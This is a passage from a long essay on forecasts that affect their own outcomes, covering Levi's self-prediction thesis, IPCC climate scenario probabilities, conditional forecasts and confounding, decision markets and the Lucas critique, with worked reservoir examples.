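Levi says explicitly that such probabilities need not be incoherent, though critics often describe him as saying they are. The chair could hold a probability for her own decision without contradicting herself, as long as she didn't use it to work out what her options were worth. Levi thinks a probability with no such use serves no purpose.

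### What the bet measures

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) rejects both arguments. His main objection to the bet is that the chair's willingness to accept it together with cutting doesn't show that she would accept it on its own. If she had any doubt that she would cut, she might well refuse to pay nearly the whole payout in advance.

Levi replied that this doubt doesn't arise in his example, because the chair chooses the bet and the cut together, and anyone who controls an action must believe that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she has to bet on Monday and vote on Friday, she can decide only the bet on Monday. She may then predict Friday's vote as she would predict anyone else's, because she isn't yet deliberating about it.

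This defence answers Rabinowicz's example but seems to make the thesis much narrower. People often deliberate for days, and the chair might spend all week deliberating about a vote she can't cast until Friday. If on Wednesday she may assign a probability to how she will vote, deliberation excludes prediction only at the moment when she could act.

The decision theorist James Joyce raised a different objection in 2002, that a bet measures a belief only if taking the bet doesn't affect the outcome. In the reservoir example, suppose the bookmaker instead offers the chair a bet that pays if she leaves withdrawals alone. Leaving them alone costs her 25 more than cutting them, so she won't pay anything for a bet that pays 10. If the bet pays 50, she should accept at any price below 25 and then leave withdrawals alone to collect. If it pays 500, she should accept at any price below 475. Her fair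 price as a share of the payout has risen from zero to 50% and then to 95%. Her opinion about what she would have done without the bet hasn't changed, so these percentages can't be measuring that opinion.

Levi accepts that the betting rate doesn't reveal a degree of belief here. He concludes that the person deciding has no useful probability, while Joyce concludes that betting is the wrong way to find it. Joyce's conclusion seems more natural, because betting can change the degree of belief it is meant to measure, and that doesn't show that the person has none.

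In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), the philosopher Alan Hájek rejected all the main arguments for the thesis. He also argued that if people can't have probabilities for their own options, they have gaps in their beliefs whenever they deliberate, and these gaps would undermine the usual rules for conditional probability and for learning from evidence. A chair with no value for *c* has no overall probability of a shortage either, though she may need one today, for instance to decide whether to book emergency water tankers before they sell out. Hájek suggests many other uses for probabilities of one's own options, contrary to Spohn's claim that they have none.

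Levi welcomes some of the consequences of his thesis. Robert Aumann showed in 1987 that rational players who share the same probabilities will reach a pattern of play called a correlated equilibrium. Those probabilities cover every player's moves, so each player must assign probabilities to her own. Levi thinks his thesis rules out doing so. For Holmes and Moriarty, the thesis would mean that a newspaper could publish the chance that Holmes goes to Dover and Moriarty could rely on it, but Holmes couldn't use it as an opinion about himself while choosing his station.

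### Several beliefs that would all be correct

In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova thinks that a puzzle remains despite his objections. She describes the thesis more broadly, as the claim that a person deliberating should not take account of evidence about what she is likely to do. Suppose the chair learns that nine out of ten water boards in her position put off rationing. An outsider should obviously use this figure to predict her decision. But it would be odd for the chair to conclude from it that she will probably put off rationing too, as though the decision were not hers.

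David Velleman's *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) offers an explanation. Suppose that believing she will cut withdrawals would lead the chair to cut them, and believing she will leave them alone would lead her to do that instead. Velleman argues that she is entitled to adopt either belief, even if the earlier evidence favours the other, because evidence is meant to guide people to true beliefs and whichever one she adopts will turn out true. Joyce later took a similar view, that someone who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence.

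Under Levi's thesis, the chair has no probability for her own choice, whereas under Velleman's view, more than one belief about it would be correct. She has to choose between those beliefs by considering which outcome would be better, as does the hydrologist who could correctly publish either 0.1 or 0.9.

The freedom Velleman describes has limits. A smoker who has tried to quit nine times can't make it true that she will quit just by believing it. Her record is evidence about how much her beliefs affect what she does, so she can't set it aside. Also, only the person deciding has this freedom. Velleman thought people mistake it for proof that the future is causally open, when an observer who knew enough might be able to predict their decisions exactly.

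### Who is doing the forecasting?

Levi's argument doesn't apply to an outside observer. The hydrologist can accept or refuse a bet on the board's decision, but she can't make the decision. Her price for the bet depends on how likely she thinks the cut is, which is what the bet is meant to measure. Levi agrees that someone who isn't deliberating about an act may assign it a probability.

The philosopher Amanda Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers the claim, which would also apply to outsiders, that an agent's free choice may not always be predictable, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't choose at random. This is easiest to imagine when she learns of the prediction. If the chair is determined to do the opposite of whatever the hydrologist announces, the hydrologist can't correctly announce whether the chair will cut.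 But once the hydrologist knew what she was going to announce, she could still write the correct answer in a sealed envelope. The difficulty comes from telling the chair, as it did with the board's trigger.

Most thresholds that interest forecasters depend on many people, each of whom makes a decision and also observes everyone else. Suppose a town of a thousand households avoids a shortage only if more than 500 of them save water. One resident follows Levi and refuses to put a probability on her own choice, but thinks each of the other 999 households is as likely to save as not, independently of the rest. The chance that more than 500 households save is then 50% if she saves and about 47.5% if she doesn't, so her forecast is a range 2.5 percentage points wide. In a town of a million households where more than half had to save, the range would be less than a tenth of a point wide.

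The gap is much larger for someone with power. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about greenhouse gases, saying that the world's governments together have significant control over emissions, while a national government has some and a business has little or none. So a probability of high emissions might be just what an insurer needs, but of doubtful use to a meeting of all the world's governments. But such a meeting doesn't decide as one person, so a minister preparing for a climate summit needs probabilities for what other countries will do, even if she treats her own country's policy as open.

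### Forty scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists publicly argued over a similar question in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published a special report with 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios came from six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about factors such as economic growth and technology. The IPCC called scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts" and gave none of them a probability. It also warned readers not to infer probabilities from how often a result appeared in published scenarios. Many studies had used the same older scenario as a reference, it noted, so a common result might only show that researchers had copied from one another.

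Climate models run on these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 °C to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100. The top of the range in the previous assessment was 3.5 °C. Readers wanted to know how likely 5.8 °C was, but the assessment gave no indication.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that May. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), he argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how to respond, and that if the scientists gave no probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. He took 3.5 °C as an example threshold and showed that the chance of passing it depended on which assumptions the user combined.

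As a simplified example, suppose the chance of passing 3.5 °C by 2100 is 60% in a scenario where the world keeps burning coal and 10% in one where it switches to cleaner energy. Three users who accept the same climate science can still get very different overall probabilities. One who considers the two scenarios equally likely gets 35%, one who thinks the clean scenario is four times as likely as the other gets 20%, and one who thinks the reverse gets 50%.

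Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they urged researchers to study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences are based on repeated measurements and observed frequencies, and that emissions are different because they depend on what people choose to do.

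This reply contains two arguments that are easy to confuse, and the one about frequencies has little to do with choice. There is only one Earth, so nobody can observe how often a planet like it warms by 3 °C when carbon dioxide doubles. In a passage on "objective" and "subjective" probabilities in its 2001 assessment, the IPCC noted that nobody can test most interesting complex systems often enough to find the frequency of an important event. If the lack of frequencies ruled out probabilities for emissions, it would also rule them out for the climate's response, where physicists routinely use them.

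The argument about choice is closer to Levi's, but it applies more to some readers of IPCC reports than to others. A government deciding on a carbon tax shouldn't treat its own decision as something to forecast, like the weather. But a city engineer designing a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions. She is an observer, so she can ask how likely high emissions are without contradicting Levi's argument.

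The scenario authors had further reasons, which the IPCC (2007) set out when it reviewed the controversy six years later. The lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass the panel's review. They doubted that anyone could give reliable probabilities for social and economic trends after 2050, and noted that scientists couldn't agree on a range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. These reasons concern deep uncertainty, and would have been good reasons for caution even if nobody could have influenced emissions.

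### Filling in the missing numbers

Within months, researchers had begun to supply the probabilities. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, combined 35 of the scenarios with probability distributions for uncertain features of the climate. The most important of these was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They took 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C as its 90% range. They divided its distribution into 25 equally likely slices and the distributions for three other factors into five slices each. They then ran every combination through a simple climate model, for a total of 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 simulations.

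They found a 90% chance that warming from 1990 to 2100 would be between 1.7 °C and 4.9 °C, with a median of about 3.1 °C. Warming outside the IPCC's range of 1.4 °C to 5.8 °C looked very unlikely, with a 1.7% chance of falling below it and a 0.6% chance of exceeding it.

Wigley and Raper assumed that all 35 emissions scenarios were equally likely, because the IPCC had said that none was a best guess. Schneider had said users would do this. But equal weights are still a judgement about probability, and an odd one, since they depend on how many scenarios of each type the modellers wrote. If they had written twice as many high-emission scenarios, the same method would have given extreme warming a higher probability, though no one had learned anything new about the future. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that the assumption needed more investigation.

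They also limited their forecast to a world without policies to reduce climate change, so it was conditional even though it came with a 90% range. It left out the choice that governments most needed to make, but it still depended on many other human choices, such as those that affect economic growth. Some choices that affect warming were hard to exclude. For example, high emissions in several scenarios would cause severe ozone pollution, and Wigley and Raper thought that governments might act against this pollution for reasons other than climate change, which would also reduce warming. They expected rapid warming to prompt action too. Neither reaction is reflexive, because people would be responding to dirty air and hot summers rather than to a forecast.

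In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) described reactions to the forecasts themselves as "largely intractable in the context of prediction". That is a weaker claim than saying no correct probability exists, and probably a fair one. The hydrologist can learn from other droughts, but anyone estimating how the world's emissions respond to a published probability would need to separate the effect of a few IPCC reports from that of oil prices, elections and everything else.

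Dessai and Hulme asked what people adapting to climate change need, and thought the answer depended on the decision and the timescale. They proposed combining scenarios with probabilities that are conditional on them. They also argued that any single scenario has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, because there are infinitely many possible futures. Experts can still judge one cluster of similar scenarios more likely than another. For example, emissions almost certainly won't follow one particular line on a graph, but it still makes sense to ask how likely they are to exceed a given level in 2050.

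Nakicenovic returned to the subject the same year with three colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They worried that policymakers would find most credible whichever expert probabilities suited their own values. Schneider had feared that users would invent numbers if scientists didn't provide them. Both problems seem likely, so they don't favour either side very much.

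More usefully, Lempert and colleagues suggested starting with a policy and asking how likely a bad outcome would have to be before another policy became better. In the reservoir example, the chair could ask this about dry winters. Suppose a shortage happens only if two dry winters come in a row and she doesn't cut. If a shortage costs 100 and the cut costs 30, cutting is worthwhile when the chance of two dry winters is above 30%. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 40% or 70% can then agree that she should cut. The method still needs a probability for the weather, often only a rough one, but it doesn't need one for the chair's own decision.

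### When will warming pass 1.5 °C?

The IPCC adopted something close to Dessai and Hulme's proposal. Its 2007 assessment showed a separate probability distribution for warming under each of three emissions scenarios, but did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Later reports kept this division, and physical scientists stated how likely a given amount of warming is if emissions follow a certain path.

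The clearest example for thresholds is the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. It gives central estimates under five scenarios of when warming will pass each level above the 1850–1900 average.

| Emissions scenario | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2025–2044 | Not crossed by 2100 |
| Low | 2023–2042 | Not crossed by 2100 |
| Intermediate | 2021–2040 | 2043–2062 |
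| High | 2021–2040 | 2037–2056 |
| Very high | 2018–2037 | 2032–2051 |

These are averaging periods, not horizon ranges. Temperatures vary from year to year, so the IPCC averages them over 20 years and reports the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the threshold. It takes the middle of that period as the crossing time. An entry of 2021–2040 therefore means a crossing in about 2030, and it would still span 20 years if scientists knew the crossing date exactly. The report gives the uncertainty separately. Because a crossing is defined by a 20-year average, 2024 didn't count as one, even though it was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average.

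The table also shows how much the argument about human choice depends on the threshold. For 1.5 °C, the crossing times in the lowest and highest scenarios are only seven years apart, because past emissions and slow-changing energy systems largely determine the next decade of warming. For 2 °C, emissions determine whether the crossing happens this century. A forecaster could have given an overall probability of passing 1.5 °C by 2040 without predicting much about politics, but to do the same for 2 °C by 2100 she would have had to predict the decisions of several generations of governments.

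The report also expressed conditional probabilities in words. It said warming was "likely" to exceed 1.5 °C in the period 2021–2040 in the intermediate scenario and "very likely" to do so in the highest-emissions scenario. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The report did not say how likely either scenario was, though it noted that recent changes in the energy sector made the highest emissions look unlikely.

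### The scenario people called business as usual

By then, readers had been attaching a probability to the highest scenario for years anyway. In the 2010s, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) replaced the 40 scenarios from 2000. Wheatcroft and colleagues explain that the designers of the RCPs defined them by radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases cause, and not directly by emissions. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Its designers chose it to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy, but many studies of climate damage called it "business as usual", which most readers take to mean the expected outcome.

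Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters attacked this label in *Nature* in January 2020. They wanted researchers to stop presenting the scenario as the most likely outcome, because it required about five times as much coal use by the end of the century, and falling clean energy prices made this increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year, arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had come within 1% of it. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on very uncertain emissions from land-use change, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the scenario's.

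The two sides were partly answering different questions. The scenario can match past emissions well and still be a poor guide to 2100, because its enormous growth in coal comes later. But the dispute supports Schneider, because the scenario had no official probability and many papers came to use a phrase that implied one.

This case may also be partly reflexive, meaning that the forecasts affected the outcome. Forecasts of severe warming helped to persuade governments to subsidise solar and wind power, and as these became cheaper, the forecasts became less likely to come true. Nobody has measured how much of the change came from the forecasts. Industrial policy and concern about energy security also contributed, so the forecasts were not the only reason the scenario became less plausible.

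### Putting the probabilities back

Some researchers kept assigning probabilities to emissions. Webster (2002) described scenarios with "known probability characteristics", based on projections of human activity over the next hundred years. In 2017 the statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues fitted a model to each country's past population, income and carbon emissions per unit of income. They projected a median warming of 3.2 °C by 2100 and put the chance of staying below 2 °C at 5%. Their model assumed that the future would resemble the past, including any effects of earlier climate policies, so it could not predict a sharp change in policy.

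Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) collected experts' judgements about future emissions in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*. As the title indicates, these judgements did not support Wigley and Raper's equal weights. A more recent preprint, *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, infers the relative likelihood of scenarios that climate modellers already use by comparing the emissions each one requires with the emissions in many simulations of the economy.

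The demand for probabilities increasingly comes from finance. In *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, Riccardo Rebonato argues that investors can't value assets or compare risks using scenarios that deliberately avoid probabilities. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) is part of the same project. One of Rebonato's methods assumes as little as possible beyond essential constraints. The other starts with the carbon price that economists recommend and adjusts it for how governments have acted on such advice. Both give a median warming of about 2.7 °C in 2100 and an average of about 2.95 °C, with a very low probability of holding warming to 1.5 °C.

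The methods' agreement is somewhat reassuring, though two methods can share a mistake. The adjustment for politics treats governments the way the hydrologist treats the water board, as people whose record is evidence about what they will do next. An investor can reasonably use the result. But for the reason Velleman gives, it would be a mistake for a finance minister to conclude from it that her own carbon tax would probably fail to pass, and so not propose one.

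The newest climate scenarios still come without probabilities, so an engineer designing a sea wall has to decide how much weight to give each one. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues proposed them in 2025 for the next round of climate models and published the final design in 2026. The seven scenarios run from high emissions to very low ones, and some change direction partway through the century as policy tightens. The highest is well below the old extreme, which the designers now consider implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. They have therefore judged one future less likely than others based on what people have chosen and will probably keep choosing, which the scenario writers of 2000 declined to do.

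## Does stating the conditions remove the feedback?

When the water board rationed water only if the forecast probability of a shortage was above 0.5, the hydrologist had no correct probability to publish. She can avoid the problem by publishing a 90% chance of a shortage if the board doesn't ration and a 10% chance if it does. Publishing these numbers may change the board's decision, but the number for whichever decision it makes will still be correct.

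Both numbers are still probabilities. The hydrologist could leave them out and announce only that rationing makes a shortage less likely. Publishing that statement wouldn't make it false either, but the board probably already knew it.

### What forecast-invariance requires

Write F for the published forecast, A for the board's decision and Y for the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome given A forecast-invariant if

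P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that the forecaster publishes F. In words, once you know what the board decided, the chance of a shortage doesn't depend on which forecast the hydrologist published. A diagram can show whether this holds:

F → A → Y

Each arrow means that one thing can affect the next. Here the forecast can affect the reservoir only through the board, so A separates F from Y, which is called d-separation. If A and Y have no hidden common cause, we can test for d-separation by checking that every chain of arrows from F to Y passes through A.

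Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 1 is about a forecaster who knows the diagram but not how strong or sudden the effects are. It assumes that A and Y have no hidden common cause. If A separates F from Y, she can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists; otherwise she cannot.

The first half of the proof assumes that publication can't affect the chance of a shortage given the board's decision. That chance is then the only correct forecast. For the second half, Boeken and colleagues suppose that some chain of arrows gets from F to Y without passing through A, and they construct a system that fits the diagram but makes every forecast wrong. They pick two different probabilities for the outcome. The outcome has the second probability if the forecaster publishes the first for at least one decision, and the first probability otherwise.

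Few real systems are this extreme. When A doesn't separate F from Y, a correct forecast may still exist, as it does when people react gradually to a single published number. But the diagram alone doesn't show that one exists, so the forecaster needs to know how people react, which she hoped to avoid by stating a condition. Boeken and colleagues also concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

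### When the forecast bypasses the condition

Households read forecasts too. Suppose they see the hydrologist's figure for what happens without rationing, call it *q*, and use less water the higher it is. The diagram now has two routes:

F → board's decision → Y

F → household use → Y

Suppose the chance of a shortage without rationing is 0.9 − 0.3*q*, where *q* is the published probability. Publishing 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.63. The correct number to publish is about 0.69, the solution to *q* = 0.9 − 0.3*q*. So the hydrologist is solving for a fixed point again, this time inside one branch of a conditional forecast. If households react as suddenly as the board did, a fixed point may not exist.

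She could add household use to the conditions, or she could replace both conditions with total withdrawals, since the board and the households both affect the reservoir through the amount of water people take out. She would then forecast the chance of a shortage for each level of withdrawals. Farmers who fill their tanks after reading the newspaper would change which of these forecasts applies, but not the probability it gives.

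The drawback is that the board doesn't control total withdrawals. It can order rationing, but to use the new forecast it has to estimate how much water people will take after the order, which the hydrologist no longer does for it. A condition even closer to the outcome makes this worse. For example, publishing the forecast "If the reservoir is at 21% in August, there is a 95% chance that it falls below 20%" would hardly affect its accuracy, but the board would find it almost useless for planning.

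For some thresholds, no practical condition can remove the feedback. Suppose a regulator announces that a bank has a 40% chance of failing if the central bank doesn't lend to it. Depositors who see the forecast withdraw their money without waiting for the central bank's decision. To make the forecast invariant to its own announcement, the regulator would also have to condition on how much money depositors withdraw, which is most of what people wanted to know.

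### What the board's decision reveals

A conditional forecast can also mislead when it affects the outcome only through the stated condition. Suppose dry and wet winters are equally likely, and the chance of a shortage is as follows.

| | No rationing | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Dry winter | 90% | 30% |
| Wet winter | 30% | 10% |

The board's engineers can tell in advance whether a winter will be dry or wet, but the hydrologist can't. The board rations before dry winters but not before wet ones. A shortage therefore follows 30% of the decisions to ration and 30% of the decisions not to.

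The forecast "a 30% chance if the board rations and a 30% chance if it doesn't" would be perfectly calibrated. It would also suggest that rationing is useless, even though rationing cuts the risk by two thirds in either kind of winter. If the board always rationed, the chance of a shortage would be 20%, and if it never did, 60%. The winter confounds the comparison because it affects both the board's decision and the outcome. Statisticians write P(Y | A) for the chance of a shortage when you observe the board's decision, and P(Y | do(A)) for the chance when someone imposes the decision regardless of the winter.

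Confounding also makes the outcome depend again on what the hydrologist publishes. If an alarming forecast makes the board ration regardless of what its engineers think, shortages follow 20% of its decisions to ration. After a reassuring forecast, the board rations only before dry winters, and shortages follow 30% of those decisions. In the diagram, the arrows from the forecast and the winter both point into A. Under the full rules of d-separation, looking only at cases with the same value of A opens a route between these two causes. If the board rations despite a reassuring forecast, its engineers must have foreseen a dry winter. An extension of the theorem lets the forecast depend on facts that also affect the outcome, such as the depth of snow in the mountains, if the forecaster can observe them and conditions on them too.

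Users of forecasting software that answers "what if" questions can make the same mistake. A user enters two future paths for something she controls, such as a price, and reads the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of changing it. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) describes a way to test for this mistake with artificial data in which a hidden variable affects both the variable the user controls and the outcome. Because the researchers generate the data, they know the true effect and can compare it with the software's estimate. They can also remove the hidden variable's influence on the controlled variable, which gives the data that an experiment would have produced.

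### Betting on decisions

This problem is central to a long argument about decision markets, in which people bet on what will follow from each option. An early set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, *Conditional Markets*, used the example of moving American troops. Traders would price the chance of war if the troops moved and the chance if they didn't, and whoever had to decide could use the difference as advice. Bets on the option not taken are in effect void. Hanson listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

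The blogger Dynomight considers the problem much more serious in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is Hanson's name for government by such markets). In one example, traders think a company would do slightly better under a new chief executive, but they have heard that the chair of the board may hate the current chief executive enough to wreck the company. Her firing him would mean the rumour is probably true, so traders bet on a lower share price if he is fired, even though they think firing him would raise it. Dynomight credits *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, as the earliest general statement of the point.

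Dynomight also devised a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser tosses only the coin whose contracts cost more when the market closes, and refunds traders who bought contracts on the other coin. A day before the close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

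Coin A is the better bet for anyone who has to choose now, but traders should pay more for B. If B is the heads coin, its price rises, the organiser tosses it and traders collect $1. If B is the tails coin, its price falls and traders get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth nearly $1. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment with real traders, they priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

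Hanson accepts this result in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and someone uses that information to decide. He would prevent this by letting people with inside information trade and closing the market just before the decision. In the reservoir example, the engineers would bet on what they knew about the winter, and the prices would reflect it before the board met. If the board might decide on any of several dates, Hanson would hold a market before each one, with waiting as an extra option.

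In *Decision Selection Bias*, he calls the problem rare because it reverses the market's advice in few of the cases he plots. But those cases are hypothetical patterns of share values, so they don't show how often real boards act on information the market lacks. He also suggests that organisations randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise adopt, to give traders an unbiased estimate of what happens without the change.

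A commenter asked whether traders would need to bet specifically on the random rejections. Judging by the reservoir example, they would. Suppose the board cancels 5% of its planned rationing at random. The chance of a shortage across all winters without rationing rises only from 30% to about 33%, because most of those winters are still wet. But the chance is 90% in the winters when rationing is randomly cancelled, compared with 30% in the dry winters when it goes ahead. That difference of 60 percentage points is the true effect of rationing in a dry winter.

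A water board could conceivably agree to this, but governments won't randomly cancel troop movements or carbon taxes to improve a forecast, so forecasters usually have to work out the effect of a decision from other knowledge. That is fairly easy for the physical part of a system. The hydrologist can calculate how much higher the reservoir will be if people take out a fifth less water, without knowing when boards usually order such cuts, but she has no similar calculation for how farmers will respond.

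### When people learn the new policy

Even a sound estimate of cause and effect may go out of date. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) requires anyone forecasting an intervention's effect to assume that no hidden cause distorts the past estimate and that the effect carries over to a future in which other things have changed. For example, rationing may have worked well in the 1990s because people had large lawns to stop watering, and it may work less well if lawns are now smaller.

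The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), gave a reason to expect such changes whenever policy changes. He was criticizing large statistical models of the economy, which appeared to show that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Economists had built these models by estimating how consumers and firms behaved in the past, and assumed they would respond the same way under any policy. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their responses by changing their expectations.

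Consumer spending was one of his examples. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a steady share of the income they expect over the long run, and a temporary windfall has little effect. Suppose they spend 90% of long-run income, and three quarters of the past variation in income came from lasting changes. Past data will then show people spending about 67.5 cents of each extra dollar, since 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. A government that uses this figure to forecast the effect of a one-off tax rebate will expect far too much spending, because people know the rebate won't last. The same figure will be too low for a permanent tax cut.

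Lucas acknowledged that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept re-estimating the equations, and when recent forecasts had all been too high or all too low, they corrected the next one. This works when behaviour drifts slowly, but forecasters can't use it to predict how people will respond to a policy they have never seen. A good record under the old policy is therefore weak evidence that a conditional forecast about a new one will be accurate.

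The hydrologist has the same problem. Suppose her 5% chance of a shortage after a cut comes from years when the board cut withdrawals without warning. If the board adopts a standing rule to cut withdrawals whenever the reservoir falls below 40%, farmers will see the cut coming and fill their tanks at 42%. The 5% would then be too low. Forecast-invariance doesn't prevent this, because the farmers are reacting to the board's rule, not the forecast. She should at least say whether her condition is a surprise cut or a known rule.

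Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Glenn Rudebusch, who in 2005 found the critique to be of modest importance for models of monetary policy, with Jesper Lindé, who argued in 2001 that a standard test can't detect its effects in small samples. If Lindé is right, failing to find shifts in behaviour is only weak evidence that there were none.

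One common defence is that people barely notice small changes in policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) traces this argument to Eric Leeper and Tao Zha, among others. The argument is reasonable for a minor change in interest rates but much less helpful for thresholds, because the policies that might prevent a crossing are often large and well publicised.

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) offers a more general way around the critique. It assumes that people care only about the path they expect a policy instrument, such as the interest rate, to follow, not why it follows that path. If economists know how people reacted to various past surprises about current and future interest rates, they can combine those reactions to imitate a new rule. This is similar to forecast-invariance, with the expected path of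 interest rates in the role of A.

The assumption fails if a policy also reveals something, such as when a rate cut makes people think the central bank has seen bad news. The method also requires effects to be proportional to the size of the change, and McKay and Wolf consider it less suitable for lasting shifts such as a new inflation target. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls a related result "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. It checks an example in which two models of the economy behave identically under the existing interest-rate rule and confirms that they diverge under a stricter one, so no amount of data from the old rule could show which model to use.

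### Someone still has to forecast the board

Suppose the hydrologist is right that the chance of a shortage is 90% without rationing and 10% with it. A farmer deciding what to plant still has to weight those figures by the chance of rationing. If he thinks that chance is 80%, his overall chance of a shortage is 26%.

The hydrologist could save him the trouble by publishing the 80% chance of rationing herself. But farmers who read it may start filling their tanks, and the board may hear from so many of them that it changes its mind. Her forecast of the decision would then affect the decision, which is the kind of feedback she had removed from her forecast of the shortage.

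If the board uses the two conditional numbers, the hydrologist may also be able to publish an overall chance. When Boeken and colleagues switch to conditional forecasts in their Covid-19 example, they also give the policymakers a new rule, to choose the action with the lower forecast risk. A water board that followed this rule would ration, and the hydrologist could correctly publish an overall chance of 10% beside the two conditional numbers.

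That works only if the board ignores the third number. If it still follows its old rule, it will see 10%, see no need to act, and leave the city with a 90% chance of a shortage. The two conditional numbers would still be correct, but they would not have made a correct overall forecast possible. The same problem could arise if a newspaper averaged the two branches into one figure and the board read the newspaper instead of the report.

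### Warnings about a future without new action

Many forecasts of disaster leave the condition unstated. "The reservoir will run dry by 2030" may mean that the speaker expects it to, or that it will unless someone acts. Stefan Schubert calls the first a prediction and the second a warning in his forum post *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (extended April 2016), and says that people shift between the two. He thinks forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, partly because extending a trend is easier than working out who will try to stop it. He calls this sleepwalk bias. His examples include past forecasts that resources would run out and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

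The size of the error depends on how likely people are to act. In the original reservoir figures, the chance of a shortage is 60% without a cut and 5% with one. If there is an 80% chance that the board makes the cut, the overall chance of a shortage is 16%. A reader who takes the 60% as a prediction will be far too pessimistic, even though the hydrologist has made no mistake.

Schubert also sees why someone might prefer the ambiguity. Readers expect people to act against a looming disaster, so they can easily dismiss "there will be a disaster if nobody acts". An outright prediction is more alarming and may provoke the response that makes it false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later blog post, suggests that this is why climate scientists sometimes sound gloomier in the media than in their papers. It recommends publishing a separate probability for each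 response, which keeps the warning without exaggerating the overall risk. A commenter on the post adds that readers should take many unconditional predictions as forecasts of a "default trajectory", the course events will follow without new action.

The evidence for sleepwalk bias is thin. Schubert lists disasters that people averted, and a commenter lists others that they didn't, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Neither list is a representative sample of forecasts, so neither shows whether forecasters are too pessimistic on average. Another commenter asks for such a sample, but nobody provides one. Schubert agrees that people sometimes sleepwalk, especially when a threat arrives quickly, is hard to see or can't be stopped unless rivals cooperate. A reservoir falls slowly and visibly, so the board will probably act, though each farmer may wait for the others to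 cut back first.

Reading a warning as a default forecast helps only if readers know what the default includes. Suppose the board already has a by-law that requires rationing below 25%. "No new action" could then mean several things, and the chance of a shortage would be very different under each.

| What stays the same | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Withdrawals, with the board ignoring its own by-law | 60% |
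| The by-law, with no further measures | 35% |
| The way the board and the public usually respond to droughts | 16% |

The 60% applies to a future that hardly anyone expects. The 16% is effectively an overall forecast, so publishing it can change the outcome if the usual response to a drought includes reacting to forecasts. The 35% is the most useful to a board considering further measures, because it shows what the existing rules would achieve. It needs to include the date of those rules, because a measure that is new this year will be part of the default next year.

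The default also has to describe an imposed condition, not an observed one, since boards often do nothing because it has rained. In the example with the engineers, a shortage followed 30% of the decisions not to ration, but the chance would have been 60% if the board had never rationed. A warning about inaction should use the 60%. A careful one might read: "If the board keeps the rules in force on 1 March 2027 and adopts no others before the end of 2028, whatever the weather, there is a 35% chance of a shortage."

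Few people will repeat all of that. One of Schubert's commenters quotes the cartoonist Scott Adams, who lists Thomas Malthus among people who wrongly predicted disaster, for saying the world would run out of food. Another commenter objects that Malthus predicted this only if the population grew without limit, which he didn't think had to happen.

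## Does a range of dates escape the feedback?

"Six to fifteen years" is much easier to repeat than a forecast with all its conditions. It also looks harder to invalidate, because people can hasten or delay a crossing without pushing the date outside the range.

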